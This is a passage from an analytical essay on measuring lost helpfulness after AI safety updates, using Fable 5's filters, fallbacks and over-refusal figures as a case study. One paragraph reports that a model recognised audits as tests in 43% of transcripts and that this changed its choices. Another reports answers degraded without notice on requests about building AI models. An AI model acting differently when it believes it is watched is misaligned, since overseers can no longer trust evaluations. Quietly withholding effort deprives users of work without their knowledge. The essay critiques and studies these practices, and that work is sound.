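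That description is less reassuring than it sounds, and a paired analysis would be more sensitive. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 points is 19 extra refusals. If the model alone refuses 1% of the conversations, an analyst who treats those with and without filters as two separate samples gets a standard error of about 0.22 points, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.08). But added filters can only turn answers into refusals. If the analyst scores the same answers with and without the filters, all 19 differences are new refusals, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 4 in a million, which shows that the filters do add refusals.

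The non-inferiority test is more useful here. With 19 losses and no gains in 5,000 conversations, the standard error of the paired difference is about 0.09 percentage points, and the upper bound on the increase is about 0.52 points. The filter would pass with a margin of 1 point and narrowly fail with a margin of half a point. The loss is therefore real but tolerable for most purposes, and Anthropic could have made a stronger claim than "not significant".

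The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. In a product that handles a million conversations a day, that would be 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate of 0.38%. Some of those refusals would be correct, since real traffic includes harmful requests, so both figures probably overstate the harm to ordinary users.

The drop in extra refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% probably matters much more to some users, such as chemistry teachers, than these averages suggest. The filters look for help with weapons, so their mistakes are likely to affect people who ask about chemistry and biology. If such people sent 1.5% of traffic and received every extra refusal, the 2025 filters would refuse an additional quarter of their conversations, and the 2026 filters would refuse an additional 3% or so.

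### The newest system cards

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presented its November release as a test of whether users had lost anything. At the launch of Fable 5.2, Anthropic wrote that testers found it communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models, and that it produced output up to 30% faster. Both are relevant to everyday users, but testers' impressions have no non-inferiority margin or confidence interval, and a faster model can still refuse requests more often.

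The safety half of the card has a similar gap. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's judgement that the model falls short of the company's next threshold for biological risk, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. When a developer sets no figure beforehand, a slightly worse result can always look tolerable, whether the test measures biological risk or everyday helpfulness.

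Fable 5.2 also raises doubt about whether test prompts still measure what users get. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, which has the same weights as Fable 5.2, during an automated audit of its behaviour. They found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

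Those transcripts came from an audit of misbehaviour, not from benign questions about medicines. Still, a harmless prompt written to look dangerous is quite easy to recognise as a test. A model that recognised it might answer more or less readily than it would answer a worried parent. Requests drawn from real traffic are the best protection against this, because they look like what users send.

The chapter on model safety in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mainly about "safe completions", OpenAI's name for training a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. For example, someone who asks about a risky chemical reaction might get the general principle without the quantities. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's report on an October update to two other models, uses the same heading.

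Safe completions are probably better for users than refusals, but they make losses in helpfulness harder to measure, because an update could remove detail from thousands of answers without increasing the number of refusals. Developers that train their models to give safe completions therefore have more reason than others to publish a graded measure of helpfulness.

Both companies already have part of a non-inferiority test. Their recent cards include HealthBench, which scores answers in health conversations against checklists written by doctors. A developer that ran a benchmark like this on its full product, with the filters on, before and after each safety update would have a non-inferiority test for perhaps a tenth of its traffic.

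OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied a launch that focused mostly on work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the "go-to model for everyday work" and claims that both models do better on demanding tasks. Even if real, those gains are weak evidence of how well the models handle everyday personal requests, such as help wording a condolence card.

Developers sometimes disclose a loss in helpfulness plainly. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that on cybersecurity-related coding tests the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. Customers also need to know the size of each change and the largest loss Anthropic would have accepted.

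### The Fable 5 filters from June to September

Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, is the most instructive public case because Anthropic openly chose to block some harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets its filters to catch some requests it knows are probably benign, and that it set a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The filters were even stricter for biology, where almost all queries were blocked at launch and flagged requests went to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

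Anthropic's June system card reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts related to its usage policy and users' wellbeing. Within days, a news story appeared under the headline *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Both accounts can be true, because the card described how often the model itself refused, while users were being blocked by the filters.

Outside testers found the same pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions. So "under 5% of sessions" was a fair average, but it did not describe the experience of a biology student, whose questions nearly all went to the weaker model.

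Under one restriction, Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests about building advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls this the damaging part of the safety story and quotes the company's reason, which was to avoid speeding up rival developers with weaker safeguards. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) drew attention to the same passage the day after launch.

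Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An overall test would not detect a loss that small. But if those organisations sent 0.1% of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get worse responses, with no refusal or notice that they could count or report. Some of the affected work was building competing models, which Anthropic's terms forbid. A university group working on training software could not tell whether the limits applied to it.

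On 12 June a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. It returned on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic said came "at the cost of flagging benign requests more often" in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic told users the direction of the change and the work it affected, which is more than many release notes do, but gave no figure. Within days, Mercor reported a drop of roughly 10 points on its benchmark, but it had chosen the tasks, and they were not a sample of what programmers send. Anthropic could have counted the flagged requests in its own traffic.

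On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology filter. It rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, while requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

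How much an 85% cut in biology fallbacks helped the average user depends on how common they were before the update. According to the launch figure, fallbacks of all kinds affected under 5% of sessions, so the update spared at most about 4.25% of sessions a biology fallback and left one in at most 0.75%. If biology fallbacks had affected only 0.5% of sessions, the gain would have been about 0.4 percentage points. In either case, the gain was large for nurses and students.

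Unlike a safety update, this one was meant to make the product more helpful, so the right check was a non-inferiority test of safety, using harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology. This is like saying that helpfulness held steady after a safety update. The statement leaves open how many dangerous requests the new filter misses that the old one caught, and how many more misses Anthropic would have accepted.

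By September, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter was raising fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though still more than Opus 5's. The situation has improved since July, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the original loss users have recovered, because the company has described the steps in different units: sessions, biology fallbacks, and blocks on defensive coding.

### Whether the alternative was a weaker model

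*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the June system card, makes a serious argument in Anthropic's defense. It says that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without the filters, so users would have had Opus for every request instead of for 5% of them. Anthropic argues similarly about biology, saying that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

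For users of the app, the argument largely works. Suppose Fable succeeds on 80% of requests and Opus on 70%, and the filters send 5% of requests to Opus. The product then succeeds on 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 70 = 79.5% of requests, half a percentage point less than an unfiltered Fable and 9.5 points more than Opus. As long as Fable is the better model, the product can't be worse than Opus alone at any fallback rate. Even a biologist whose questions all went to Opus would be no worse off than before the launch, except that they would pay more for a model they couldn't use.

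API customers who had not set up fallback got no answer to a flagged request, so their success rate would be 0.95 × 80 = 76%. That is still better than Opus, but the advantage disappears once the filters flag 12.5% of requests. A security firm might well exceed that rate. It could limit the loss by continuing to use Opus, but only if it knew its own flag rate.

The argument is relevant to whether to release the model, but much less to what users lose once they have it. Anthropic needs the comparison with Opus to justify the June launch, but the June version is still the baseline for the July filter. Given the export controls, the immediate alternative in early July may have been no Fable 5 at all. But a developer can always say that the alternative to a filtered model is a weaker one or none, and this argument would justify a filter that flagged 50% of requests as readily as one that flagged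 5%.

It also leaves out a third option, a better filter. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% within two months of launch. If the new filter still catches the requests it should, most of the biology fallbacks in June protected nobody. The June decision could still have been right, because waiting would have kept the model from everyone else without helping biologists in the meantime. But the later cut suggests that a deliberately broad filter should come with a date for narrowing it and a published count of the requests it catches. The commentary itself calls for Anthropic to reduce fallback to 1% and then to 0.1%, while describing the problem as hard.

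Later versions strengthen the case for releasing early. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as the most capable public model at its release by a considerable margin, even with its filters. A user could reasonably have chosen it in September, but a comparison with other models doesn't show whether the safety measures made Fable 5.1 less helpful.

### Complaints, ratings and small outside tests

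When developers don't publish a figure, people rely on users' complaints. Users who posted in the Fable 5 threads in June and July were right that something had changed. According to paddo, users in July insisted that the model had become dumber, when a filter was passing hard tasks to Opus 4.8. They had noticed a real loss but guessed the wrong cause. Users had also noticed GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI's measurements detected it.

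As with the protests over GPT-4o, the threads can't show how large the loss was. In a product with a million sessions a day, a fallback rate of 4% affects 40,000 sessions and a rate of 0.4% affects 4,000, and either could easily produce 400 angry posts.

One person's good experience is no better evidence. The commentator who defended the June launch had run into the filters only when trying to ask Fable about its own system card. If 5% of sessions trigger fallback, more than a third of people will not see it in 20 sessions.

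App store ratings add little evidence because they reflect prices, outages and login problems as well as the quality of answers, and because old reviews outweigh new ones. If an app averages 4.7 stars over a million reviews, ten thousand new one-star reviews lower the average only to 4.66. A developer or journalist who wants to use ratings could compare only the new reviews posted before and after the update, and read a random sample to see how many mention refusals or worse answers. Even then, people who leave reviews are not a representative sample of users.

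Small outside tests are more useful because they count blocked questions out of a known total. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering a range of academic subjects, and counted how many the filter blocked. It ran Opus 4.8 as a control, so that a question both products declined would not be attributed to Fable's filter alone. It also recorded the exact software version and warned that Anthropic could retune the filter at any time. The questions are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

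The design is good for finding which subjects set off the filter but poor for estimating how much helpfulness is lost in everyday use. Virology exam questions are much more common in MMLU than in ordinary traffic, and few people ask a chatbot to choose between four answers. The small number of questions per subject also makes the estimates imprecise. If the filter blocks none of 50 questions in a subject, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

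Outside testers can rerun their work and publish every test item, but only developers have the traffic from everyday use, and they mostly keep their items private. A developer could close much of this gap with little effort by publishing its live product's fallback and refusal rates each month, broken down by broad topic and language and counted per request in the same way every time. This needs no graders because filters log their own decisions. These rates would have shown, for instance, how the July filter affected debugging requests while people were still arguing about whether the model had changed.
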